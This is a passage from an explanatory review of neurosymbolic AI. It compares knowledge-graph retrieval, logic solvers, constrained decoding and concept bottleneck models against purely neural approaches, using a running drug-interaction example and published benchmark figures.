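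The two studies differ in their tasks and network designs, so each could be right about its own case. Neither found that the advantage disappeared, but both used little computation by the standards of foundation models, so the ordinary network could still catch up at a larger scale. The largest runs by Brehmer and colleagues used about 1/60,000 of the computation used to train Chinchilla, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh limited each model to what would fit in the memory of one graphics chip.

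The measured advantage of equivariant networks also depends on how researchers count computation. Brehmer and colleagues compare models by theoretical computation, but equivariant networks use current chips less efficiently, so their practical advantage may be smaller. They note that two of their models with the same theoretical computation could differ tenfold in actual training time. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware and still found that the equivariant networks improved faster.

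The best-known evidence on the other side is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 to predict the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 2 had built rotational symmetry into the part of the network that positions the atoms, but AlphaFold 3 relied on data augmentation instead. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in an equivariant design. AlphaFold 3's success shows that a leading scientific model does not need exact symmetry.

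However, AlphaFold 3 also changed many other things, including how it generates structures, and one finished system doesn't show how two designs would compare as both grow. Its developers still used their knowledge of the symmetry, but moved it from the network's design to its training data. Data augmentation works only if someone already knows that a rotated protein is still the same protein.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) provides more general support for learning symmetry from data. It measured how closely image-recognition networks respected symmetries and found that model size, the amount of data and the training method could matter more than their design. Some networks designed to respect a symmetry broke it in practice because of small errors in how they sampled images. But all types of network respected symmetries less well on new images, and on unfamiliar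 kinds of image, than on their training data.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers to see whether language models can replace networks with built-in structure. In several fields, researchers tried text alone and later put the structure back. Some protein models now include symbols for three-dimensional shape as well as the amino acid sequence. Chemists reconnected their language models to graph-based tools because models that read molecules as strings of text couldn't reliably keep track of rings and branches. One study that Rezaee cites changed only how the text described each graph, and the same model's accuracy on the same questions varied by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

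A single person chose the papers for this review, and larger models may overcome some of these failures. Still, the results match the scaling studies' finding that built-in structure remains useful for problems with an exact, known regularity. A symmetry of physics has no exceptions for a larger model to discover, whereas Sutton's examples mostly concern knowledge that was incomplete and sometimes wrong, such as human ideas about good chess moves.

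### Exercises from a knowledge graph

Developers can also leave the network and its loss unchanged and use structured knowledge to write the training examples. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova and colleagues propose this as a way to train small specialist models. The drug graph shows how a program could turn a path into an exercise:

1. Choose a path, such as "fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9" followed by "CYP2C9, breaks down, warfarin".
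2. Have a language model write a question that requires both links: "A patient on a stable dose of warfarin starts fluconazole. What will happen to the level of warfarin?"
3. Use the path to write the answer and the reasoning: fluconazole inhibits the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so the level rises.
4. Check that the question doesn't give away the answer and that the reasoning uses every link.
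5. Start training with single links and move on to longer paths.

The exercises can make up for a fact being rare in ordinary text. Under the invented recall formula used earlier, the larger model had a 10% chance of recalling an interaction that its training data mentioned ten times. It would need about 230 mentions to reach 90%, and the small model would need about 2,300. A program could write that many varied exercises from one path. Applying these counts to exercises assumes that each one teaches as much as a natural mention, which may be too optimistic if the exercises are all alike.

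Belova and colleagues argue that this kind of generated data also avoids model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier ones. This is plausible where the graph contains facts from outside the model. But the language model still writes the questions, so its style, and possibly its social biases, can enter the training data. If every pharmacist in the questions is a woman, a correct graph of drug interactions will not prevent the new model from learning that pattern.

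Some evidence suggests that structured knowledge can help small models. Velasquez and colleagues cite a project that extracted a graph of common-sense knowledge from GPT-3 and used it to produce a model 100 times smaller that was better than GPT-3 at common-sense reasoning. Because the facts came from GPT-3, the gain probably came from selecting and organising them, or from training the small model for one purpose. To isolate the graph's contribution, researchers would have to compare two copies of the same small model, one trained on graph-based exercises and the other on an equal amount of ordinary text from the same sources.

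The method needs a graph, but most specialised fields don't have a complete one. GraphMERT, the 80-million-parameter model from Belova and colleagues described earlier, is an attempt to extend a small graph automatically. It starts with about 100 million tokens of high-quality text and an expert-checked seed graph with at least 100 or so triples for each type of relation. During training, words in the text and items in the attached triples are hidden, and the model learns to predict them. It can then suggest new triples, and a reviewer can trace each one to a source sentence.

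In the diabetes test, 68.7% of GraphMERT's triples used relations in a way that fitted the ontology, compared with 43.0% for the 32-billion-parameter language model. Additional cleaning raised GraphMERT's factual accuracy score to 76.9% and the language model's to 55.6%. These results measure the quality of the graphs, not of any model trained on them, but they show that a small model with the right structured knowledge can beat one with 400 times as many parameters at a specialised task.

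A graph with this many errors would still be poor training data. If 76.9% of its triples were true and the errors were independent, both links would be true in only 59% of two-step paths, and all three in 45% of three-step paths. Longer paths, which should be the most useful for training a model to reason, would therefore also introduce the most false conclusions. Belova and colleagues recommend that experts edit and audit the graph, which brings back some of the labour that automatic extraction was supposed to save.

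Correcting the graph also doesn't update a model that has already been trained. Pharmacists who find a false triple can fix it in the graph within minutes, but the model will keep what it learned from the old exercises until someone retrains it.

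## How can structured knowledge be connected to a trained model?

Software can avoid this retraining by consulting the graph when a doctor asks a question. The model's weights don't change, and a correction to the graph takes effect with the next question. The software can add retrieved facts to the model's input, pass the problem to a program that does the reasoning, or restrict the model's output.

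### Retrieving facts from a knowledge graph

Suppose a doctor asks, "My patient takes warfarin. Can I add fluconazole?" A system that retrieves from a graph could handle the question like this:

1. It picks out the drug names and matches them to entries in the graph. A brand name such as Coumadin has to lead to the entry for warfarin.
2. It follows the links outward from both entries and finds that they meet at an enzyme: "fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9" and "CYP2C9, breaks down, warfarin".
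3. It adds these triples to the model's prompt, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the software displays the triples beside it.

This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up material for the model to answer from. Ordinary RAG splits documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. This works well if a leaflet discusses fluconazole and warfarin together. But if one document describes what fluconazole does to the enzyme and another describes what the enzyme does to warfarin, the second may rank below dozens of passages that mention warfarin for other reasons.

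Many organisations have documents but no graph. GraphRAG systems can build one. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) divides the process into three steps: an AI model extracts concepts and links from the documents, the system retrieves the part of the graph relevant to a question, and a language model uses that part and the question to write a response.

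The software can guarantee that the triples on the screen are in the graph and that the model received them. The answer is reliable only if the software also matched the names correctly, the graph is accurate and has no relevant gaps, and the model relied on the triples. The display doesn't show whether the model used the triples or answered from its weights, but a developer can test this by replacing a triple with a false one and checking whether the answer changes. The doctor can at least check the displayed facts, which is impossible with facts stored in weights.

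### When a graph beats plain text

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary RAG with several graph methods under the same conditions in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. The table shows results with an 8-billion-parameter model writing the answers. The first two columns measure how closely the answers match the reference answers, and the last two give the percentage of correct answers. The mixed set includes the unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is that the documents don't contain enough information.

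| What the system retrieves | Single facts | Linked facts | Mixed set | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 98.7 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 97.3 |
| Text passages chosen with a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |
| Graph entries and detailed summaries | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
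| High-level summaries only | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 19.3 |

Plain text did best on questions about single facts, while the better graph methods led by a few points on questions that link several facts. Triples alone did badly on everything except unanswerable questions, where a system that often finds nothing has an advantage. Triples alone also omit conditions such as the dose. HippoRAG2, the best method on questions that link several facts, uses the graph as an index to find passages and then gives those passages to the model.

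With high-level summaries, the model declined to answer only 19% of the unanswerable questions (last column), probably because a summary nearly always contains something on the general topic. This is worrying for a hospital, because a doctor who asked about a drug missing from the documents might get a confident answer based on related drugs.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, ran a similar comparison on old novels and medical guidelines. On questions that required connecting several facts, HippoRAG2 scored 53.4 on the novels, against 42.9 for the better version of plain-text retrieval. Its lead was much smaller on the medical guidelines, at 62.0 to 58.6, possibly because guidelines already put related facts next to each other, so a graph adds less. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored only 47.0 on the same medical questions, so a poorly chosen graph method can perform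 worse than using no graph.

The methods also differ in how many tokens they use. For each medical question, plain-text retrieval used about 950 tokens and HippoRAG2 about 1,000, while Microsoft's system used 40,000 or 333,000, depending on the type of search. Neither study tested drug interactions, but a question that depends on a shared enzyme resembles their linked-fact questions, and a question about the maximum dose of one drug resembles their single-fact questions.

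A hospital can use both methods. On the mixed set, Han and colleagues found that 13.6% of questions got a right answer only with a graph method and 11.6% only with plain text. When they gave a 70-billion-parameter model the results of both searches, it did 6.4% better than with the better single method, but every question required two searches.

### Keeping the graph complete and current

Graphs that software builds from text can have large gaps. Han and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to build graphs from text, and only about 66% of the names that answered the test questions appeared in them. A doctor could mistake such a gap, like missing information about a newly licensed medicine, for evidence of safety.

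A stronger model builds a better graph. When the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, accuracy on the mixed set was 65.8% with plain text, 71.2% with a graph built by GPT-4o-mini and 75.1% with one built by GPT-4o. But the share of unanswerable questions that the system correctly declined fell from 91.4% with plain text to 88.7% with the GPT-4o-mini graph and 81.1% with the GPT-4o graph.

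Building a graph is also slow. For the mixed set, preparing the text for ordinary search took 135 seconds, while extracting a graph of triples took 7,702 seconds, or 57 times as long. Searching that graph took about eight times as long as searching the text. A graph with summaries took 5,560 seconds to build but was slightly faster to search than the text.

The alternative is to have experts write the graph, but Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, list the difficulty of acquiring and representing knowledge as one reason enthusiasm for expert systems collapsed after the 1980s. Velasquez and colleagues are more optimistic, pointing out that a graph isn't tied to one task, so its owner can reuse it, and that users can extend it as needs arise. They also describe how Amazon uses language models to build a graph of common-sense knowledge from customer data, a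 job people have usually done by hand, though such a graph can take on the biases of its sources.

How much work it takes to keep a drug graph current depends on its design. Two thousand drugs form about two million pairs. If the graph records interactions pair by pair, pharmacists must consider 2,000 more pairs for each new drug. If it records which enzymes each drug inhibits and which enzymes break it down, they add only a handful of links for the new drug, and a general rule derives many of the interactions. But the rule also spreads errors. If the graph wrongly recorded that a new drug inhibits CYP2C9, the rule would produce a false warning for every drug that this enzyme breaks down.

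Removing old facts may be harder than adding new ones. If a later study shows that a drug doesn't inhibit an enzyme after all, extracting triples from that study won't necessarily delete the earlier link. A graph that stores the source and date of each triple at least lets pharmacists find every triple taken from a discredited paper.

### Handing the problem to a solver

Retrieval leaves the reasoning to the language model. A symbolic solver can do the reasoning instead, with the language model as its translator. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, split the work into three stages, which would look like this for the drug question:

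1. The model translates the problem into formal logic. The facts become *Inhibits*(fluconazole, CYP2C9) and *BreaksDown*(CYP2C9, warfarin). The pharmacists' rule becomes "for all *x*, *y* and *z*, if *Inhibits*(*x*, *y*) and *BreaksDown*(*y*, *z*), then *RaisesLevel*(*x*, *z*)". The question becomes *RaisesLevel*(fluconazole, warfarin).
2. The solver assumes that fluconazole does not raise the level of warfarin, combines this with the rule and the facts, and reaches a contradiction. It returns "true".
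3. A language model or a fixed template turns "true" into a sentence for the doctor.

If the facts come from a knowledge graph, they are already in a formal notation, so only the question and the patient's notes need translating.

The solver guarantees that its answer follows from the formulas, so the answer is correct if the formulas are a faithful translation and the facts and rules are true. As with proof assistants, a valid deduction can answer the wrong question. It remains unclear why the model produced a particular translation, but a pharmacist who knows the notation can read the translation and look for mistakes.

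In a variant, the model writes a computer program instead of logical formulas. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) calls these program-aided methods. They suit arithmetic, such as working out a dose from a patient's weight. *Knowledge graphs as pedagogical bridges for symbolic reasoning in hybrid AI systems* (Delgado Vera and Sinche-Guzmán, 2026) gives the example of Khan Academy, whose AI tutor passes numerical problems to a calculator because this is more accurate than predicting the digits with a language model.

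Solvers help most when the rules are explicit and there are many possibilities to search. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o on logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet. GPT-4o solved 28% by reasoning in words and 72% by writing code for a solver. On the hardest puzzles, the figures were 9% and 62%. Scheduling drugs in a hospital is a similar problem. If a nurse can give each of nine drugs at any of four times of day, there are 262,144 possible timetables, and a solver can search them all for one that keeps certain drugs apart.

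On a test of everyday scientific reasoning, where many of the rules are implicit in the wording, using a solver cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 27%. Both results exaggerate the solver's effect. On the puzzles, the solver version reached 72% when the prompt included a worked example of good code, but only 38% without it. On the scientific questions, the solver version had no example, so a better prompt might have reduced the loss.

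### Where translation fails

A translation can fail visibly, when the solver can't run the formulas, or silently, when the formulas run but mean the wrong thing. The table gives rough outcomes per 100 problems for GPT-4, based on results from Pan and colleagues.

| Test | Formulas did not run | Ran, wrong answer | Ran, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 20 | 16 | 64 |
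| FOLIO, after repairs | 14 | 17 | 69 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission questions) | 67 | 13 | 20 |

Since the solver's deductions are sound, nearly all of these failures come from the translation. Any others come from errors in the tests. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, found errors in 22 of the 204 FOLIO problems they examined.

To repair a formula, the system sent the solver's error message back to the model and asked for a new version. Right answers rose by about four in 100, but silent failures also rose by one or two in 100. An error message shows where a formula breaks the rules of the notation, but not whether the formula matches the meaning of the original sentence. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) cites earlier evidence that repairs can reduce accuracy by introducing more errors of meaning.

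Visible translation failures are often trivial. *LOGICPO* (2025) counted 126 translation errors that Logic-LM made on FOLIO with GPT-3.5, 84 of them syntax errors. A common syntax error is to write *Inhibits*(fluconazole, CYP2C9) in one line and *Inhibits*(fluconazole) in another, although a predicate must always have the same number of terms. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) proposes that small models list their predicates first, so that a second model can correct such mistakes before any formulas are written.

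A translation can also fail without producing an error. One example from Olausson and colleagues included the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and the fact that Harry had read *Walden*. The translation left out that Harry was a person, so the solver couldn't conclude that he had gained knowledge and returned "uncertain". A drug system would make the same mistake if a rule applied to "antifungal drugs" and nothing in the formulas classified fluconazole as one. LINC's "true" and "false" answers were right more often than those GPT-4 reached by reasoning in words, but LINC missed more cases where one of those was the correct answer. This caution is sensible as long as doctors don't read "uncertain" as "no interaction found".

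A check that takes little extra computation can catch some silent failures. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, ran the solver twice on each problem, once with the question and once with its negation. Every question had a definite answer, so if the solver returned the same verdict both times, the translation had to be wrong, and the model tried again. In the Harry example, this check would reveal that something was missing. It would not detect that a model had misread "inhibits" as "activates", because those formulas give a definite but wrong answer.

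Some statements also have no simple equivalent in the logic above. "Doctors usually avoid aspirin with warfarin" is one, because the logic can express "always" and "sometimes" but not "usually". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the notation limits what their system can handle and suggest logics that include probabilities as a possible extension.

### Restricting what the model can write

Software can also enforce a formal rule while the model generates text. Suppose the hospital requires every reply about fluconazole with warfarin to contain the words "bleeding risk". An instruction in the prompt makes the model likely to include them, but Ctrl-G, a system presented in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), guarantees that they appear.

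The rule first becomes a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads text one token at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If we treat each word as one token, this rule needs only three states. The machine starts in state A, and the word "bleeding" moves it to state B. From B, "risk" moves it to state C, another "bleeding" keeps it in B, and any other word sends it back to A. Once in C, the machine stays there, and it accepts a text if it is in C when the text ends.

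At each step, the software needs to know how likely each possible next token is to lead to an acceptable text. Calculating this with the language model would mean adding up the probabilities of an astronomical number of continuations. Ctrl-G therefore trains a hidden Markov model on text that the language model has written. This is a much simpler model, in which each token depends only on a hidden state and each hidden state depends only on the previous one. That simplicity lets the software work backwards from the end of the text and calculate the chance of success for every combination of hidden state and automaton state. It then chooses the next token *x* with probability

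*p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) *s*(*x*) / Σ*ᵧ* *q*(*y*) *s*(*y*)

Here *q*(*x*) is the language model's probability for *x*, *s*(*x*) is the estimated chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule if *x* comes next, and the sum covers every possible next token *y*. Suppose the reply so far is "This combination increases the" and the model gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.2 and "dose" a probability of 0.8. If the estimated chance of satisfying the rule is 0.6 with "bleeding" and 0.05 with "dose", the products are 0.12 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.16, raises the probability of "bleeding" from 0.2 to 0.75.

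The guarantee holds even when these estimates are inaccurate, because any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy gets *s*(*x*) = 0, and the software never chooses it. Poor estimates do make the writing worse. Zhang and colleagues show this with a tool that blocks these tokens but doesn't estimate the chances of the others. Asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", it wrote something unrelated and then attached the phrase.

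To evaluate Ctrl-G, Zhang and colleagues had several systems continue 800 story passages or fill a gap in them. In most cases the new text had to contain certain phrases, stay within a length range of at most 32 words, or both. Ctrl-G used a language model with 7 billion parameters and a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion. Three people rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules it had to follow. A text counted as a success if it obeyed the rules and scored above 3.

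| System | Continuing a story | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 24% |
| Ctrl-G | 92% | 79% |

Ctrl-G followed the rules every time, while GPT-4 followed them in 57% of story continuations and 36% of gap-filling tasks. The raters still preferred GPT-4's continuations, scoring them 4.40 on average against 4.08 for Ctrl-G. They preferred Ctrl-G's writing for filling gaps, by 3.67 to 3.44.

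The guarantee covers only the form of the text, so the model could satisfy it with a false sentence such as "There is no bleeding risk", which contains the required words. The hospital could demand a longer phrase from the knowledge graph, such as "fluconazole raises the level of warfarin", but the model could still write "It is a myth that" in front of it. Zhang and colleagues also tried using rules of form to improve reasoning. On 293 school mathematics problems where the 7-billion-parameter model had failed to use all the numbers in the question, they encouraged it to mention them. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points but was still only 28.3%.

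In principle, an automaton can express any rule about texts of limited length, but a complicated rule may need an enormous automaton, and the extra computing time per token grows roughly in proportion to the automaton's size. The hospital can change its rules without more training, but it would probably need a new hidden Markov model if it switched to a new language model. It also needs access to the language model's token probabilities. The language model remains as opaque as before, since the method doesn't explain the model's choice of words where the rules allow several.

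### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Pan et al. and Olausson et al. each ran the same tests on GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4. The table compares each model's accuracy when reasoning in words and when using a solver.

| Test and system | GPT-3.5 | Gain | GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, Logic-LM | 48.3 → 71.5 | +23.1 | 68.1 → 79.7 | +11.6 |
| LogicalDeduction, Logic-LM | 48.3 → 62.0 | +13.7 | 75.3 → 87.6 | +12.4 |
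| FOLIO, Logic-LM | 57.8 → 61.3 | +3.4 | 70.6 → 78.9 | +8.3 |
| AR-LSAT, Logic-LM | 22.5 → 25.5 | +3.0 | 35.1 → 43.0 | +8.0 |
| PrOntoQA, Logic-LM | 83.0 → 85.0 | +2.0 | 98.8 → 83.2 | −15.6 |
| FOLIO, LINC | 54.9 → 62.6 | +7.7 | 75.3 → 72.5 | −2.8 |

The gain shrank in four of the six rows and grew in two. A solver raises accuracy only if the model translates problems correctly more often than it solves them unaided, and a better model improves at both. On AR-LSAT, the share of translations that ran rose from 11% to 33%, so the solver could answer more of the problems. On PrOntoQA, all of GPT-4's translations ran but only 83% gave the right answer, while its own reasoning was already almost perfect.

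LINC and Logic-LM have conflicting results for GPT-4 on FOLIO, though LINC's small loss could easily be due to chance. The results differ partly because Olausson and colleagues compared LINC with a stronger baseline, the majority vote of ten answers reasoned in words. Logic-LM also used the model's own reasoning whenever its formulas didn't run, so its score includes some correct answers that the solver didn't produce.

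McGinness and Baumgartner tracked performance on PrOntoQA over a longer period, testing leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. By the last date, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had near-perfect scores without a solver, so adding one could barely improve their accuracy. However, models with under 15 billion parameters also reached near-perfect scores when they translated the problems for a solver, and they needed only about 20% of the computation used by DeepSeek's R1, a large reasoning model. The problems took at most three steps of deduction, so the study doesn't show whether models without a solver would do as well as those with one on longer problems.

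In Han and colleagues' retrieval experiments, by contrast, the graph's advantage over plain text on the mixed set grew from 2.0 percentage points with the 8-billion-parameter model to 5.4 with the 70-billion-parameter one, possibly because the larger model made better use of the linked facts. The experiments compared two model sizes, not two generations, and a future model might find the links in plain text by itself. But better reasoning wouldn't supply missing facts, such as those about a drug licensed last month.

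Ctrl-G's lead in constrained writing did narrow between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 49 percentage points to 36 in continuing stories and from 77 to 55 in filling gaps. Newer models may well have narrowed it further. A guarantee can still be worth having when little accuracy is left to gain. If a model followed the hospital's rule 99.9% of the time unaided, and doctors asked it a million questions a year, 1,000 replies would still lack the warning.

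## Do hybrid systems deliver the clarity, fairness and efficiency they promise?

Advocates of neurosymbolic AI expect hybrid systems to be easier to understand, easier to make fair, and less demanding of data and computation. The results so far depend heavily on whether a system's symbols mean what people think they mean, and on what researchers compared the system with.

### Predicting named concepts first

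A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions in a row:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The network *g* turns an input *x*, such as an X-ray, into values *ĉ* for a short list of concepts that people have chosen. The function *f*, which can be a simple formula, turns those values into the answer *ŷ*. Developers need training examples labeled with both the concepts and the answer.

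For the drug warning, suppose the concepts are "takes an enzyme inhibitor" (*c*₁), "poor kidney function" (*c*₂) and "earlier bleed" (*c*₃), each with the value 1 or 0, and that

probability of a bleed = 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* = −4 + 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ + 1.5*c*₃

A patient with all three has a probability of 62%. A doctor who knows that the patient stopped taking fluconazole last month can set *c*₁ to 0, which lowers the probability to 18%, whereas an ordinary network has no such entry to correct.

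Koh and colleagues warn that editing a concept shows how the model's prediction depends on it, not what would happen in reality. Swelling may help a model predict arthritis without causing the disease. If the patient is still taking fluconazole, the doctor can't tell from the 18% what stopping the drug would achieve.

Bottleneck models are less accurate than ordinary networks on some tasks but not on others. On knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, the best bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 on a four-level scale, compared with 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, bottleneck models were wrong 20% to 24% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%. The most accurate bottleneck model for birds learned *g* and *f* together. Training them together can change how *g* computes a concept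 if that improves the answer, but the concept may then match its name less closely.

According to *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the value of correcting a concept depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to look at. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people, who either sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate or told two species of sparrow apart. Some saw the answers of a model that was right on eight items out of ten.

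On the emails, people were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. Letting people change the concepts didn't affect the 83% figure, and the gap between 81% and 83% could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues found benefits only when the task felt difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people used the controls. A doctor can check "poor kidney function" against a blood test, but doctors would be more likely to disagree about a concept such as "frail".

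### Symbols with the wrong meanings

Koh's models had labels for every concept. Many hybrid systems do without them because labels are expensive. Their developers supply a rule and the correct final answers, and rely on the rule to give the concepts their meanings. This can lead to a reasoning shortcut, in which a system satisfies its rules but gives its internal symbols the wrong meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues analysed the problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) and found it difficult to deal with. Marra and colleagues use two cases to explain it.

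In one case, a network classifies three pictures of handwritten digits, and its only training signal is the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labelling every picture as zero, because 0 + 0 = 0. If the pictures show 3, 5 and 8, the network gets all three wrong but its training error is still zero, and more examples of the same kind would not change this.

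The standard version of this exercise gives the true sum as a number, so the network can no longer succeed by reading everything as zero. It may still make other mistakes. For example, if 3 and 5 appear only as a pair with the sum 8, the network can swap them and still get the sum right. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 3 as well.

The other case is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. It can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time it should. Its explanation for stopping would then cite a red light that isn't there. If developers reuse the same concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians, it would classify a pedestrian as a red light and drive on.

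Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a formula for the number of shortcuts that a task allows:

shortcuts = (number of readings *α* for which *β*(*α*(*v*)) = *β*(*v*) for every *v* in the training data) − 1

Here *v* is a true combination of concepts, *α* is a fixed way of reading each combination as itself or another, and *β* is the rule that turns a combination into an answer. Subtracting one excludes the correct reading. Suppose the car has three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations means "go" and seven mean "stop". If all eight occur in training and the network can confuse any of them, it could read each "stop" combination as any of the seven. That allows 7⁷ − 1, or 823,542, shortcuts.

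A drug-warning system could make the same kind of mistake. If its rule is to warn when a patient takes an enzyme inhibitor or has poor kidney function, it could confuse the two and still give every warning correctly. A doctor who trusted the system's explanation might then stop a drug that was not causing the danger.

### Repairs and their limits

Marconato and colleagues review about ten ways to prevent shortcuts. The table shows six of them.

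| Repair | How it works | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | People mark the pedestrians and red lights in training pictures. | Labels are expensive, and in the worst case every combination of concepts needs them. |
| Give a few examples of each concept | The network assigns a picture to the concept whose examples it most resembles. | The examples of each concept have to form a distinct group. |
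| Add a rule | A rule that red and green lights never occur together helps to separate red lights from pedestrians. | Some tasks, such as addition, have no rule that anyone could sensibly add. |
| Add a task | The network learns the products of digits as well as their sums. | Every task needs its own labels, and a suitable task may be hard to find. |
| Rebuild the input | The network has to redraw the picture from its concepts, which is impossible if every digit is "zero". | It can still swap two digits, and redrawing a street scene is very difficult. |
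| Process objects separately | The network reads each digit alone, so it can't mix up their positions. | Software has to isolate the objects first. |

Researchers have tested four methods on the driving task, including labelling the concepts, and none prevented every shortcut. A large pretrained model could supply the labels more cheaply, but such models sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

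When a shortcut can't be removed, a system can still flag the concepts that the shortcut might affect. A method called bears trains several networks, typically five to ten, to give the right answers while using different concepts where the rules permit it. If some networks label a scene "pedestrian" and others label it "red light", averaging their predictions gives low confidence about both concepts but still high confidence about green lights. This shows users which parts of an explanation to distrust and developers which concepts to label first.

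Concept bottleneck models can also get the rule *f* wrong, because they learn it as well as the concepts. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate without correcting the rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that learns whether the sum of two digits is odd. If its training data include every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one, the model can learn a rule that fits all the data but fails on the missing combination.

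Even a hybrid without shortcuts is only partly transparent. Marra and colleagues point out that its explanation accurately describes the symbolic steps but not how the network, *g*, arrived at the symbols. This can still be an improvement for a doctor, because checking whether a patient takes fluconazole is much easier than checking a probability of 0.8.

### Bias that people can inspect

A knowledge graph can be biased because of what it contains or what it lacks. A pharmacist can find and correct a false triple, such as one that lists a dose as safe for everyone when it is safe only for men. Omissions are harder to notice. Wikidata, a general knowledge graph edited by volunteers, has far more entries about men than about women, and this imbalance would remain even if every entry were accurate.

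Bias in a knowledge graph is easier to measure than bias in a neural network's weights, but correcting it can still take a lot of labour. Suppose a graph lists 1,000 pharmacists, 300 of them women, in a country where 60% of pharmacists are women. Anyone can count the entries in seconds, whereas measuring the same bias in a neural network takes a carefully designed test. To correct the graph, editors would need to get the 60% figure from somewhere else, then add 750 women, each with a reliable source, or delete 500 accurate entries about men. Adding the women is especially laborious if few sources mention them.

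Named concepts can expose bias in an individual case. Suppose the hospital failed to record the earlier bleed for the patient with all three risk factors because no interpreter was available. The concept bottleneck model sets *c*₃ to 0 and gives a probability of 27% instead of 62%. An ordinary network might make the same error invisibly, but here the doctor can see "earlier bleed: no", ask the patient through an interpreter, and correct the entry. This protects only patients whose doctors ask, and it doesn't prevent the same gap in the next patient's record.

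Rules can also introduce uneven errors, even when the data are balanced. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns to read digits from pairs of pictures labelled only with the larger digit. A label of zero means both digits must be zero, but with a label of nine, either picture could be the nine and the other could be anything. With equal numbers of examples for each label, they expect the network to learn zero better than nine. A drug-warning system trained only on whether a warning was needed might similarly learn less from older patients, who often have several risk factors at once, than from younger patients with one.

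### What the efficiency figures compare

The most striking efficiency figures that Velasquez and colleagues gathered come from *PhysORD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the off-road driving model mentioned earlier. It predicts where an all-terrain vehicle will be two seconds later from its initial motion and the driver's use of the throttle, brake and steering. One small network estimates the forces on the vehicle, and another estimates how its potential energy changes with its position. Fixed equations of mechanics then compute its next position and speed, and the process repeats every tenth of a second.

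The rival was the best model published with the same dataset in 2022, a purely neural one.

| Measure | Neural rival | PhysORD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 188,800 | 5,800 | 96.9% |
| Operations per prediction | 543,664 | 127,100 | 76.6% |
| Root mean squared error | 1.370 | 0.730 | 46.7% |
| Average error in position | 0.771 | 0.586 | 24.0% |
| Average error in direction | 0.0913 | 0.0893 | 2.2% |

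The 46% improvement that Velasquez and colleagues cite for PhysORD is in root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. Zhao and colleagues observed that purely neural models sometimes predicted unrealistic paths, and a few of those can raise this measure a lot. The improvement in average position error was about half as large. PhysORD's advantage also depended on the ground, as the rival model's root mean squared error was nearly three times PhysORD's in mud but slightly lower than PhysORD's on cement.

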